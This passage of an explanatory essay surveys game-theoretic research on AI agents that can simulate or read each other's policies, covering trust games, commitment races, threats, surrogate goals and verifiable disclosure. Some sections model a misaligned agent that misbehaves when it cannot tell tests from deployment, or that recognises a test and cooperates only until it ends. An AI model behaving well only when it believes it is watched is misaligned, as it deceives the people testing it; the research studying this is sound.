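If the robot cooperates with probability q, the lender averages 120q − 100 from full trust and 35q − 25 from partial trust. These are equal when q = 75/85, or 88.2%. If the owner sets q any lower, a lender who reads the policy switches to partial trust, and the owner's average falls from 29.4 to 11.8. The owner therefore chooses 88.2%, and the lender still averages 5.9 before paying for the simulation.

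The lender will pay to simulate only if it can learn something. In equilibrium, the owner usually sends the 88.2% robot but sometimes sends one that always betrays. The lender sometimes simulates, then fully trusts the first robot and walks away from the second. Otherwise, it gives partial trust without simulating. If simulating costs 2, the paper's formulas imply that the owner sends the robot that always betrays 8% of the time and the lender simulates 31% of the time.

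| What simulation reveals | Partial trust available? | Lender averages | Owner averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulation | Yes or no | 0 | 0 |
| The draw | Yes or no | 17.6 | 20 |
| Only the policy | No | 0 | 0 |
| Only the policy | Yes | 3.4 | 17.2 |

The benefit is smaller when the lender can't read the draw. With these payoffs, the lender then gains only if simulation costs less than about 4.8, compared with 16.7 when it can.

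Partial trust helps only if it offers a better ratio of gain to risk than full trust. Here the lender risks 25 to gain 10 with partial trust, compared with risking 100 to gain 20 with full trust. Lending half the money on the original terms would not help, because the lender would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as the full loan. The lender would switch to this smaller loan only when the cooperation rate fell to 83.3%, at which point both loans would have an expected profit of zero.

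The robot must also not know how much the lender trusts it. If it did, it could treat a partially trusting lender as harshly as possible, and the general result above would apply again. Cooperation here depends on the lender hiding its own action while it reads the robot's policy.

Kovařík and colleagues extend this result to games with many levels of trust, provided that simulation costs little and the owner gains enough when the lender fully trusts the owner's robot. But the equilibrium with no loan always remains. If an owner uses the same policy every time, the lender can work it out without paying, so the option to simulate changes nothing. When simulation reveals only the policy, every equilibrium of any original game also remains.

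Reading the policy can also help when the two sides have to choose the same project before trust becomes an issue. In one of the paper's examples, if the simulator walks away after they agree on a project, it still earns 9 or 10, depending on the project, but the robot's owner loses 99. Without simulation, the owner expects the simulator to walk away, so neither side takes part and each gets 1.

With simulation, the owner can lower the robot's cooperation rate only until trusting it is worth no more than walking away. The simulator still gets 9 or 10 before the cost of simulating, compared with 1 for staying out. The owner usually picks the simulator's favourite project but occasionally picks its own favourite, which gives the simulator a reason to check.

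The researchers warn that this equilibrium is fragile. If the owner picks its own favourite slightly too often, the simulator starts simulating every time, and the owner has no reason to pick anything else. The simulator then learns nothing new from simulating, so it stops, and cooperation collapses.

### A random password restores the joint project

Hiding the draw also solves the password problem. If the partner's agent generates the password at random when it opens the account, someone who reads its policy learns only that all 456,976 passwords are equally likely. With the payoffs above, a simulator gains from guessing only if it is more than 91% sure of the password, so the project goes ahead and each partner gets 100. As with any draw, this works only if the simulator can't inspect the agent after it generates the password.

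Kovařík and colleagues combine the password problem with the partial-trust game to show that revealing less can be better for both sides. In the combined game, the owner can also refuse to play, which is worse for both sides than the lender walking away. If simulation reveals only the policy, both can still gain from partial trust. If it also reveals the draw, the lender would steal whatever the owner earned, so the owner almost always refuses to play. Both sides are then worse off than if simulation were impossible.

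### It can be hard to tell whether simulation will help

Both papers prove that it is hard, in general, to tell from a game's payoffs whether to allow simulation. Deciding whether simulation creates a better equilibrium is co-NP-hard when it reveals the draw and NP-hard when it reveals only the policy. No known method solves such problems quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The time needed can grow so fast with the size of the game that even a moderately large one takes too long to analyze.

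The policy-reading result holds whether "better" means better for both players, for one of them or for their combined payoff. The equilibria can also depend on the cost of simulation in a complicated way. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which two friends each choose a café, hoping to meet. With n cafés, the set of equilibria can change at 2ⁿ or more different costs of simulation, which is over a million for 20 cafés.

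In most games, equilibria are easier to find if simulation costs little and reveals the action the other agent will take, even when that agent chooses at random. If no two payoffs are exactly tied, each player in equilibrium either takes a single action or mixes between two. A simulator that mixes does so between simulating and one other action. A computer can then find every equilibrium in time proportional to the size of the payoff table, so a designer who knows the payoffs could check most games of this kind before allowing simulation.

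### What the simulator has to be able to rely on

The 2023 model assumes that simulation is perfectly accurate, that only one side can simulate the other, and that the simulator always best-responds to what it learns. A saver who sees that the agent will cooperate therefore can't demand a larger share from the company by threatening to walk away. Other outcomes are possible when both sides can read each other, as Tennenholtz's programs do.

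The simulator also needs to know that the agent it tests is the one it will deal with. Kovařík and colleagues point out that the other side could supply fake code or change the code after sharing it. Even if the code is genuine, the agent must not be able to tell a simulation from the real interaction. They expect this to become harder to ensure as agents grow more capable and situations more complicated.

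In the saver's game, a little deception is enough to undo the benefit of simulation. Suppose a treacherous agent recognises the test with probability r and cooperates until it is over. Betrayal then earns the company an average of 150r even when the saver checks every time, while cooperation earns 25. If the agent can fool more than one check in six, betrayal earns more than cooperation however often the saver checks, so the saver walks away, as it did before simulation was possible. The same calculation applies if the company can swap the code after the test with probability r.

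### Testing an agent several times

A simulator may only be able to run a copy of an agent and watch what it does, without seeing the agent's probabilities or the coming draw. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) includes a model of this situation, in which the simulator can test an agent several times and deploys it only if it behaves as intended in every test. The agent doesn't know whether it is being tested or has been deployed.

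In one example, the agent is misaligned, meaning that it prefers an action its user doesn't want. It gets 10 for taking that action once deployed, 1 for behaving well once deployed, and 0 if it misbehaves in any test. In the paper's model, chance decides whether each further test takes place. To see the effect, suppose instead that there are always n tests, that the agent can't remember earlier ones, and that it misbehaves with the same probability b each time. It passes every test with probability (1 − b)ⁿ, so its average payoff is:

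(1 − b)ⁿ(1 + 9b)

For up to nine tests, this is highest when b = (9 − n)/(9(n + 1)).

| Number of tests | How often the agent misbehaves | Chance that it passes every test and then misbehaves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 44% | 25% |
| 2 | 26% | 14% |
| 3 | 17% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 5% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% |

Testing keeps out some agents that misbehave. It also makes the agent behave better, because an agent that misbehaves in a test loses the chance to be deployed. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* calls this a "disciplining" effect and finds that testing makes even a misaligned agent behave well most of the time, if not always. With nine tests, the agent always behaves well, although it would still prefer to misbehave.

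The model fixes the simulator's testing plan in advance. Otherwise, a simulator that had to pay for each test would be tempted to skip some once it expected the agent to behave, just as the saver in the trust game was tempted to trust blindly. An agent that expected this would misbehave more often.

### When an owner would make simulation cheaper or more expensive

Kovařík and colleagues treat the cost of simulation as fixed in both papers, but they note in the 2024 paper that an agent's owner can often influence it. An owner who wants to be trusted can make the agent easier to understand or help pay for the analysis. In a purely hostile relationship, the owner can withhold details or make the code hard to follow.

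The examples show how far an owner would want to go.

| Game | Simulator does best when simulation costs | Simulated side does best when simulation costs |
|---|---|---|
| The saver's trust game | As little as possible | Anything below 20 |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | As little as possible | More than 1.8 |
| Joint project, password readable | More than 100 | More than 100 |

Suppose that checking the company's agent in the trust game costs $30,000. The company would gain by publishing more of the agent's code until a check costs less than $20,000, because it would then average $25,000 instead of nothing. It has no reason to lower the cost further, since only the saver would benefit.

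A subsidy could be worthwhile if the saver would otherwise walk away without checking. If the company paid the saver slightly more than the $7,000 cost of a check, the saver would always check and the agent would always cooperate. The company would keep about $18,000 of its $25,000, which is better than no deal. But Kovařík and colleagues doubt that a subsidy would work this well in practice, because the saver would be tempted to check carelessly and keep some of the money.

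In the joint project, the simulator also wants simulation to be expensive. Stealing the profits would bring it an extra 100, so its partner can safely accept only if learning the password costs the simulator more than 100. The simulator would therefore gain by giving up its ability to read the password, if its partner could be sure it had done so. In some other games, the option to simulate hurts only the simulator, as the next section shows.

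Sometimes both sides do best when simulation has a moderate cost. Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the partner chooses between the joint project and a guessing game. In the guessing game, the partner thinks of a number from such a large range that the simulator will almost certainly guess wrong. The simulator loses 150 to the partner if it guesses wrong and wins 150 if it guesses right. Either side can refuse to play, and then both get 0.

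Without simulation, the partner would choose the rigged game, so the simulator refuses to play. If simulation is free, the simulator would win the rigged game and also steal the profits of the joint project, so the partner refuses. If simulation costs 101, the simulator has no reason to pay for it to steal an extra 100 from the joint project, but it would pay to turn a loss of 150 in the rigged game into a win of 150, a gain of 300. The threat of simulation makes the partner choose the joint project more than 99% of the time.

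The simulator still has to check about a quarter of the time to deter the partner from cheating. When it checks and finds that the partner has chosen the joint project, it steals the profits, because it has already paid the 101 to check. Even so, the simulator averages about 99 and the partner more than 70.

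## When knowing less leaves an agent better off

On average, free information cannot hurt an agent that decides alone. A traveller who sees a weather forecast before packing can always ignore it. The same is true in a game if the other player's policy is fixed. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in this case the value of information, the previous section's measure of what a simulator gains from a check, is never negative.

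A player who expects a rival to learn its choice may choose differently, and the change can hurt the rival more than the information helps.

### The commitment game

Kovařík and colleagues show this with a small game. One player, the reader, chooses a row and may be able to see the other player's column before choosing. Each cell lists the reader's payoff first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
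| **Down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the reader can't look, the other player does better with Left whichever row the reader picks. The reader expects this and plays Down, so the reader gets 2 and the other player gets 1.

Now suppose the reader always looks first. It will answer Left with Down and Right with Up, so the other player gets 1 from Left and 2 from Right. The other player therefore commits to Right, and the reader gets only 1. The reader would like to insist on Down, but once the other player has committed to Right, Down would give it 0.

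Looking can hurt the reader even when it is free and voluntary. If there is any chance the other player will choose Right by mistake, the reader has reason to look, because it can then switch to Up and get 1 instead of 0. But if the other player expects the reader to look, it will choose Right on purpose.

A small penalty for looking doesn't solve the problem. If looking reduces the reader's payoff by 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which the other player chooses Right 95% of the time, and the reader looks half the time and otherwise plays Up. The reader then averages 0.95 and the other player averages 2. Equilibria like this exist for any penalty up to 2/3. The outcome in which the reader gets 2 is still an equilibrium too, but only if the other player is confident that the reader won't look.

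In the joint project, both partners wanted reading to be difficult. Here, the other player wants the reader to see its choice, but the reader wants to be unable to see it. The reader must also make this inability obvious to the other player. Deleting the other player's code unread would not be enough if that player suspected the reader had kept a copy.

### Threats that cannot arrive

The economist Schelling (1980) described the same advantage in human bargaining in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960. In one of his examples, a buyer values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The buyer makes a binding bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. A seller who learns of the bet must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the buyer knew that the seller had no way to learn of the bet, making it would only limit the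 buyer's own options.

Being unreachable can also protect an agent from threats. Schelling points out that a kidnapper can't expect a ransom without a way to contact the victim's family. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has no reason to torture his prisoner until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him, which gives Angelo someone to threaten.

Being unreachable helps a target only if it becomes unreachable before the other side commits to the threat, and only if the other side knows that the message won't get through. A threatener that doesn't know this may make the threat anyway and then carry it out, which hurts both sides. Schelling therefore advises soldiers facing a riot to show no reaction to the crowd, so that the rioters can see that their threats have no effect.

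An agent that accepts no messages also misses good offers. Schelling describes a narrower protection, in which negotiators may discuss only certain subjects. If a country's representatives are authorized to discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side can't easily use a threat about some other tariff to win concessions. A developer could similarly build a shopping agent that reads only prices and delivery terms.

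### Racing to commit first

If each side gains by committing before the other, both may rush to commit. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI agents that care only about the consequences of their actions could do this. Such agents give in to commitments they learn about, so each wants to commit before it learns about the others. As a group, they would do better if they all learned more before committing, because an early commitment is more likely to be a mistake.

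In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each decide early on to punish anyone who bullies them. They use slightly different definitions of a fair split, so each sees the other's reasonable demand as bullying. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war. Kokotajlo thinks AI agents could be more prone to this than people, since an agent could bind itself permanently by changing its own code. He presented the problem as a serious possibility, without claiming it was the likely outcome.

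The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a simpler example in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026). Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in the demand before either discovers that their demands conflict.

Suppose the resource is worth 100. If neither AI locks in a demand, they split it evenly. If one does, the other accepts what is left. If both do, they fight and get nothing. When neither can see the other's choice in time, in one equilibrium each locks in its demand with the same probability.

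| Demand each AI can lock in | How often each locks it in | Chance of a fight | Each AI averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Never | 0% | 50 |
| 60 | 20% | 4% | 48 |
| 75 | 50% | 25% | 37.5 |
| 90 | 80% | 64% | 18 |

Both AIs would be better off if neither could make commitments. There are also equilibria in which only one AI locks in its demand, but the AIs would need some way to settle which one does.

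If each AI could see the other's commitment immediately, the slower one would give way without a fight. But the faster one would take the larger share, so each would have a reason to commit before the other could see or respond. An AI known to be unable to see commitments would have less to fear from a faster rival. If neither could see them, however, they would be back in the situation in the table.

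Each AI could promise to drop its demand if the other had made an incompatible one. The Center's agenda points out that a rival could exploit this promise by demanding more, so an AI might prefer to commit to its demand unconditionally.

The Center therefore wants to encourage the kinds of commitment that help cooperation, and does not assume that every new ability to commit is good. Some of its researchers are also unsure whether slightly more transparency would help AI agents cooperate overall. Transparency makes new agreements possible and can remove private information that leads to conflict. But if agents can see only some commitments, or see them only after a delay, they may have more reason to race to commit first and still be unable to avoid a clash.

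### Threats fitted to a readable policy

A rival that can read an agent's policy can work out which threats would succeed. Suppose an attacker can threaten to destroy a company's database. Preparing the attack costs $30,000, and carrying it out costs another $10,000. The attacker is committed to carrying it out if the company refuses to pay. The company's agent pays any demand smaller than the loss the attack would cause, which is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100,000.

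If the attacker can't learn the loss, its best demand is $45,000, which the agent pays 55% of the time. The attacker then averages $20,250, which is less than the attack costs to prepare. If the attacker can read the exact limit in the agent's code or prompt, it demands slightly less than that limit and always gets paid. It attacks only companies with more than $30,000 to lose, and the attack becomes profitable, averaging about $24,500 across all companies.

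One reply is that the agent should adopt a policy of never giving in to threats and let everyone read it. An attacker that reads the policy can see that a threat would gain nothing. *Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that an agent benefits from being able to respond to offers of mutually beneficial trade, but not from being able to respond to threats. He argues that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, which does not respond to threats. He makes an exception for rivals that will accept a loss to punish particular ways of making decisions.

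An agent may not need to refuse every threat. *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* discusses policies under which the agent gives in at random, just rarely enough to make threats unprofitable. If the attacker demands $50,000, it breaks even when the agent pays two times in three. If the agent pays 65% of the time, the attacker loses $1,000 on average. This deters only an attacker who knows the policy, so here the agent gains by being transparent about it.

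A comment on that post objects that the attacker can use the same reasoning. The target hopes to prevent threats by adopting a policy that doesn't depend on what the attacker does, but the attacker can adopt a policy of making threats whatever the target does, hoping that targets will learn of it and give in. If both sides do this, the attacker carries out its threat and both lose. An agent that refuses all threats also has to decide which demands count as threats, as in Kokotajlo's example, and others may disagree.

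#### Surrogate goals

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies another response to threats, which is to assume that some will occur and try to make them less harmful. The target adopts a surrogate goal, something it would not otherwise care about, and responds to threats against that goal just as it would to threats against what it really values.

For example, the company's agent could treat a worthless file as if it were the database, giving in to threats against the file exactly as often as it would have to threats against the database. If deleting the file is easier for the attacker than destroying the database, the attacker will threaten the file instead. It can demand as much as before, but when the agent refuses, the company loses only the file.

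This requires the attacker to know about the surrogate goal and believe that the agent will act on it. The Center's agenda also lists several unsolved problems:

- If conflict becomes less costly, agents may make higher demands. Others may then refuse to go along with the arrangement.
- A surrogate goal may work only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments.
- A developer that forbids its AI to change its values without human approval could rule out surrogate goals by accident, if no human were available to approve one.

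The Center expects advanced AIs to use arrangements of this general kind by default, but thinks they could make a mistake that prevents them from doing so.

Researchers disagree about how worrying commitment races are. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that a superintelligent AI could choose a sensible commitment before imagining its rivals accurately enough for them to threaten it. The post gives its solution a 75% chance of working. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. None of this work tests real AI agents, so the disagreement rests on assumptions about how future agents will reason and what they can see.

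### News that arrives before the insurance

Besides protecting one agent from another, ignorance can help two agents who have no wish to harm each other. In *The Private and Social Value of Information*, Hirshleifer (1971) showed that learning an outcome early can prevent agents from sharing the risk.

Suppose a coin flip decides which of two agents gets 4 units of a good and which gets nothing. Each agent's utility is the square root of what it ends up with, so both dislike risk. If they agree before the flip to share equally, each gets 2 units and a utility of √2, or about 1.41. If someone announces the result before they can agree, the winner has no reason to share. One agent then has a utility of 2 and the other 0, so each agent's expected utility before the flip is only 1.

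Each agent would give up as much as 1 of its 2 units to delay the announcement, because √(2 − 1) is 1. An announcement after the agents have agreed to share does no harm. Hirshleifer observed that a community of risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded.

The agreement can fail even if one agent only suspects that the other has looked. An agent that has looked will offer to share only if it has lost, so the suspicious agent will take an offer as a sign that it has won, and will refuse. An agent that hasn't looked would therefore benefit from being able to prove it.

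Each agent would still like to be the only one who knows. In Hirshleifer's example, identical traders hold claims on corn that pay different amounts in two possible future states. A trader who alone learns which state will occur raises its expected utility from 9.54 to 10.21, at the expense of the others. If everyone learns it, expected utility stays at 9.54. Traders may therefore spend money on information that doesn't benefit them as a group.

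Early news is more useful when people can act on it in other ways. Suppose knowing the result in advance let each coin-flip agent plan better and earn an extra 0.5 units. The winner would then have 4.5 units and the loser 0.5, for an average utility of √2, the same as with insurance. If planning earned them more than that, both would prefer the early announcement. *The Two Faces of Information* studies this trade-off in a model of a whole economy. Public information helps people protect themselves against shocks but makes it harder for them to insure one another, and under some conditions it does more harm than good even when it is free and accurate.

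### Cooperation that depends on doubt

Suppose the two charitable funds from the first section face their Prisoner's Dilemma every month for 1,000 months, and both know which month is the last. Both will defect in the last month. Neither can therefore gain anything by protecting its reputation in the month before, so both defect in that month too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month, so each fund gets 3 a month instead of the 4 it would get if both cooperated.

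*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt can break this chain. Suppose Fund 2 thinks there is a 10% chance that Fund 1 can only play tit-for-tat and a 90% chance that it maximises its own payoff. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first month and then copies whatever the other side did the month before.

If the payoff-maximising Fund 1 defects while Fund 2 cooperates, it earns at most 2 more that month than it would from mutual defection. But defecting also proves that Fund 1 isn't playing tit-for-tat, and both funds then defect until the end. With many months left, Fund 1 does better to imitate tit-for-tat.

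Fund 2 also has a reason to cooperate. Compared with mutual defection, if it cooperates until Fund 1 first defects, it risks losing 1 in a single month but has at least a 10% chance of gaining 1 in every remaining month. With 50 months left, its expected gain is at least 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1, or 4.1.

Kreps and colleagues prove that the number of rounds in which either side defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. They also consider equilibria that no other equilibrium improves on for both players. With the funds' payoffs and a 10% doubt, their formula implies that in these equilibria both funds cooperate whenever more than 83 months remain, or for at least 917 of the 1,000 months. This is a conservative estimate, so the funds might cooperate for longer.

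Fund 1 would therefore hurt both sides if it proved at the start that it was an ordinary payoff-maximiser. This proof would reveal Fund 1's type without committing it to anything, whereas handing its decision to a program that Fund 2 can read would commit it.

Cooperation can survive even if Fund 2 has no doubt about Fund 1. Suppose Fund 2 knows that Fund 1 isn't limited to tit-for-tat, but Fund 1 isn't sure that Fund 2 knows. Fund 1 will still imitate tit-for-tat, and Fund 2 will act as if it were fooled, because it profits from the cooperation. The same is true if Fund 1 knows that Fund 2 knows, but Fund 2 isn't sure that Fund 1 knows this. Cooperation breaks down from the start only if the truth is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. A public announcement that Fund 1 isn't limited to tit-for-tat could therefore destroy cooperation even if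 both funds already knew it.

Whether doubt can help the funds cooperate depends on what they are unsure about. If Fund 2 is unsure only about Fund 1's monthly payoffs, and everyone knows that Fund 2 is an ordinary payoff-maximiser, both still defect throughout. If each fund thinks the other might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner, they cooperate until near the end in some equilibria but not in others.

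Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, ran an experiment to test the theory that doubt about the other player's type can help players cooperate, and concluded that it seemed to predict behaviour well. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is also possible if the players are very slightly unsure how many rounds they will play.

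## Refusing to disclose, and disclosing only what a deal needs

Fund 1 could profit from Fund 2's doubt only because nobody expected Fund 1 to prove what kind of player it was. If a fund limited to tit-for-tat could prove this without losing anything, it would have good reason to do so, and Fund 2 would take Fund 1's silence as a sign that Fund 1 was an ordinary payoff-maximiser.

### How silence gives an agent away

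Suppose agents sell a service whose quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100. Each seller knows its own quality and can prove it for free, and nobody can fake a proof. Buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

If no seller proved its quality, buyers would pay 50. Every seller with a quality above 50 would then gain by proving it. A seller at 90, for example, would get 90 instead of 50. Buyers would then know that a silent seller's quality is below 50, so they would pay that seller only 25. That gives sellers between 25 and 50 a reason to prove their quality too.

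| Buyers pay a silent seller | Sellers who gain from a proof | Average quality of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Above 50 | 25 |
| 25 | Above 25 | 12.5 |
| 12.5 | Above 12.5 | 6.25 |
| 6.25 | Above 6.25 | 3.1 |

This continues until only a seller with a quality of 0 has nothing to gain from a proof. Economists call the process unraveling, and Grossman and Milgrom each described it in 1981. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) separate two parts of the argument. Full disclosure is an equilibrium because a seller gains nothing by hiding its quality if buyers assume the worst of silent sellers. It is the only equilibrium because, in any silent group of mixed quality, the best seller would gain by proving its quality.

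Sellers get 50 on average whether they all disclose or all stay silent. Unraveling only moves money from the worse sellers to the better ones, and a worse seller can't prevent this by refusing to disclose.

DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, cite a more general condition that Hagenbach and colleagues found in 2014. The condition uses a diagram with an arrow from each type of agent to every type it would like others to mistake it for. If the arrows never form a loop, full unraveling is guaranteed. In the example, every arrow points from a lower quality to a higher one, so there is no loop.

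### When silence survives

If a proof costs 10, the worst sellers no longer prove their quality. Suppose sellers below some quality t stay silent. Buyers pay them t/2, and a seller with quality t would get t − 10 by proving it. The two amounts are equal when t = 20, so a fifth of sellers stay silent and get 10 each. The other four fifths pay for proofs, which cost 8 on average across all sellers, while the average price is still 50. If a proof costs 50 or more, nobody buys one.

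Some sellers also stay silent if buyers aren't sure that a seller has a proof to show. Suppose half of the sellers have none, whatever their quality. A silent seller might then be a good one without a proof, so buyers pay silent sellers about 41, and a seller with a proof hides it if its quality is below that. Even if only one seller in ten lacks a proof, sellers with a proof can hide it if their quality is below about 24. Buyers may also fail to infer that silence suggests low quality. If they went on paying 50 to silent sellers, every seller with quality below 50 would keep quiet.

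The argument also changes if the side that receives the proof sets the price, because no buyer gains by revealing its exact limit to such a seller. Ali and colleagues show that a very wide range of outcomes is then possible. In the earlier example with one seller and one offer, a buyer with a value between 0 and 1 gained 1/8 on average by hiding it. If the buyer can prove facts about its value, its average gain in equilibrium can be anywhere from 0 to almost 1/4, depending on which facts it proves and how the seller interprets silence.

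In the worst case for the buyer, the seller assumes that a silent buyer has a value of 1 and charges 1. A buyer with a value of 0.6 then loses nothing by proving that value and paying 0.6, so every buyer discloses and none gains anything. Concern about this kind of pressure motivated a 2008 US law that stops health insurers from basing their contracts on genetic test results.

### An inspection that shows too much

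An agent may also refuse to disclose private information because proving it would expose something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt an example about two countries that dispute a territory. Suppose the territory is worth 1 and a war would reduce each country's payoff by 0.2. Country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if its army is weak and 0.7 if it is strong, and only country 2 knows its army's strength. Country 1 offers country 2 a share of the territory, and if country 2 refuses, they fight.

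A weak country 2 expects 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from war, so it accepts any share of at least 0.1. A strong one expects 0.5 and accepts nothing less. Country 1 can therefore offer 0.5, which both types accept, and keep 0.5 for itself. Or it can offer 0.1 and keep 0.9 if country 2 is weak, but get only 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 from a war if country 2 is strong. If country 1 thinks country 2 is strong with probability q, the low offer brings it an average of:

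0.9(1 − q) + 0.1q = 0.9 − 0.8q

This is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 50%. If q is 20%, for example, country 1 offers 0.1, gets 0.74 on average and accepts a 20% risk of war.

The strong country, country 2, could invite inspectors to confirm its strength, but they would also discover a weak point in its defences, which is in one of two places. Suppose a surprise attack on the right place would bring country 1 a gain of 0.1 and cost country 2 0.15, and an attack on the wrong place would cost country 1 0.3. Country 1 won't attack blindly, since it would lose 0.1 on average. After an inspection, it would offer 0.5 and then attack anyway.

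| What the strong country does | Result | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses inspection | War | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Allows inspection | Even split, then a surprise attack | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| Allows inspection on agreed terms | Split of 0.3 and 0.7, no attack | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The strong country refuses an unconditional inspection and fights, although war destroys 0.4 of value. Its refusal doesn't show that it is weak, because both types have a reason to keep inspectors out. The arrows between types now form a loop, because a country whose weak point is at the first location would like country 1 to think the weak point is at the second, and vice versa.

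Without the weak point, a strong country would lose nothing by proving its strength, and it would gain if country 1 then offered even slightly more than 0.5. Country 1 would therefore infer that a silent country is weak, just as buyers infer that a silent seller is a bad one.

### Disclosure with conditions attached

The last row of the table requires country 2 to reveal its strength only if country 1 has bound itself to the split and to not attacking. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's model, each agent hands its decisions to a device that can read the other agents' devices. The device settles whether to disclose the agent's private information to each of the others, and then which action to take. In the equilibrium they construct, it follows two rules:

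- If all the other devices are the expected ones, disclose the private information and carry out the agreed action.
- If one device is different, disclose nothing to that agent and punish it.

If country 1 submitted a device that left room for an attack, country 2's device would keep the weak point secret and fight. With three or more agents, the punishers still share information with one another to coordinate, but they keep it from the agent they are punishing, because that agent might use it to soften the punishment.

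According to the theorem, an outcome can be an equilibrium of these devices if and only if the agents' actions can produce it and it gives every type of every agent at least its punishment level. This level is the most the agent could get if the others did their best to hurt it without telling it anything.

In the war example, the strong country's punishment level is at most the 0.5 it expects from war, so the 0.7 it gets from the deal is enough. If q is 20%, country 1's punishment level is 0.42, its average payoff if country 2 always fights. Under the deal, country 1 gets 0.9 when country 2 is weak and 0.3 when it is strong. That averages 0.78, which is also more than the 0.74 country 1 averages when inspection is impossible. But the theorem would also allow a deal that gave the strong country everything and left country 1 with an average of 0.72. Like Tennenholtz's programs, the devices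 make many deals stable but don't determine which one the countries reach.

The deal would fail if it relied on country 2's word, because a weak country would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.1. The devices can disclose only the truth, so they avoid this problem and the Myerson–Satterthwaite limit. In earlier work, Forges (2013) studied agents that could make conditional commitments but not verifiable disclosures. Those agents could reach only deals in which no agent would gain by lying.

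### Programs that disclose without simulating each other forever

These devices check whether the other devices are exactly the expected ones, so they are as fragile as Tennenholtz's copy-matching program. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also wrote a program that responds to what other programs do. It builds on the program from the first section, which cooperates with 1% probability and otherwise copies what its opponent does in a simulation.

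The new program first runs the other agent's program to see whether it would disclose its private information. If not, the new program punishes the other agent. If so, it runs the other program again to see whether that program would carry out the agreed action, and does its own part only if it would. With a small probability ε, the new program skips these checks so that the chain of simulations eventually ends.

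With three or more agents, the chain of simulations may never end. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out that if each run simulates two other programs with probability 1 − ε, it starts an average of 2 − 2ε new runs. If ε is 1%, the average is 1.98, so the number of runs keeps growing. Both teams solve this by having all the programs share random numbers, so that every simulation at the same depth stops together. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation can't reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's programs can.

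The shared numbers must not tell a program how deep in the chain it is, or it could recognise a simulation.

Because the program sometimes skips its checks, a rival can exploit it slightly. By submitting a different program, the rival can gain at most:

u((1 − ε)⁻² − 1)

Here u is the largest payoff in the game. With ε at 1%, the possible gain is about 2% of u, but the chain is certain to end only after two successive levels skip their checks, which takes about 10,100 levels on average. Raising ε to 10% reduces this to 110 levels but raises the possible gain to 23% of u. The number of runs can also grow exponentially with depth, so a practical version would need to store and reuse results. Nobody had built the program with neural networks when DiGiovanni and Clifton described it, though they expected this to be possible.

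### When people choose to reveal

People who bargain face similar choices without such devices. *Human-Agent Decision-making* (Kraus, 2016) describes experiments in which hundreds of people played "revelation games". Two players need to exchange resources to reach their goals, and neither knows the other's preferences. Each can truthfully reveal their private information before two rounds of offers. Revealing it makes a good trade easier to find, but it also makes it easier for the other player to exploit them.

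The researchers computed two equilibria, one in which both players reveal and one in which neither does, and built programs that followed them. These programs did worse than people. In the first round, people accepted the programs' offers, but the programs gained little from them. In the last round, the programs made very selfish offers, and people rejected most of them. SIGAL, a program that had learned from data how people bargain and reveal information, did better than both, and it revealed its information gradually. Kraus reports that the offers affected the players' scores more than the decision to reveal did.

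Whether a party discloses information can depend on timing. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites a 2020 experiment by Onderstal and Yang in which suppliers bid for a project. The suppliers knew which location the buyer would like best, and this location could also be the cheapest for them. If they recommended it before the auction, competition could force them to pass the saving on to the buyer, but a winner who recommended it afterwards kept the saving. Suppliers recommended the location 42% of the time before the auction, and winners did so 94% of the time after it.

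Yang and Nyarko used this idea to test a language model as a confidential mediator. Pairs of people first bargained over the sale of a web domain. After they agreed, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each person separately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. A buyer in a hurry, for example, has to hide the deadline while negotiating the price but can safely mention it once the price is fixed.

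Both sides accepted the new proposal in 65 of 75 pairs, or 87%. The proposal left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 pairs and mostly added terms such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Participants with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the deal 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those without it. Some of this difference may come from the attention participants got from being interviewed, because people in the comparison group had no conversation after their deal.

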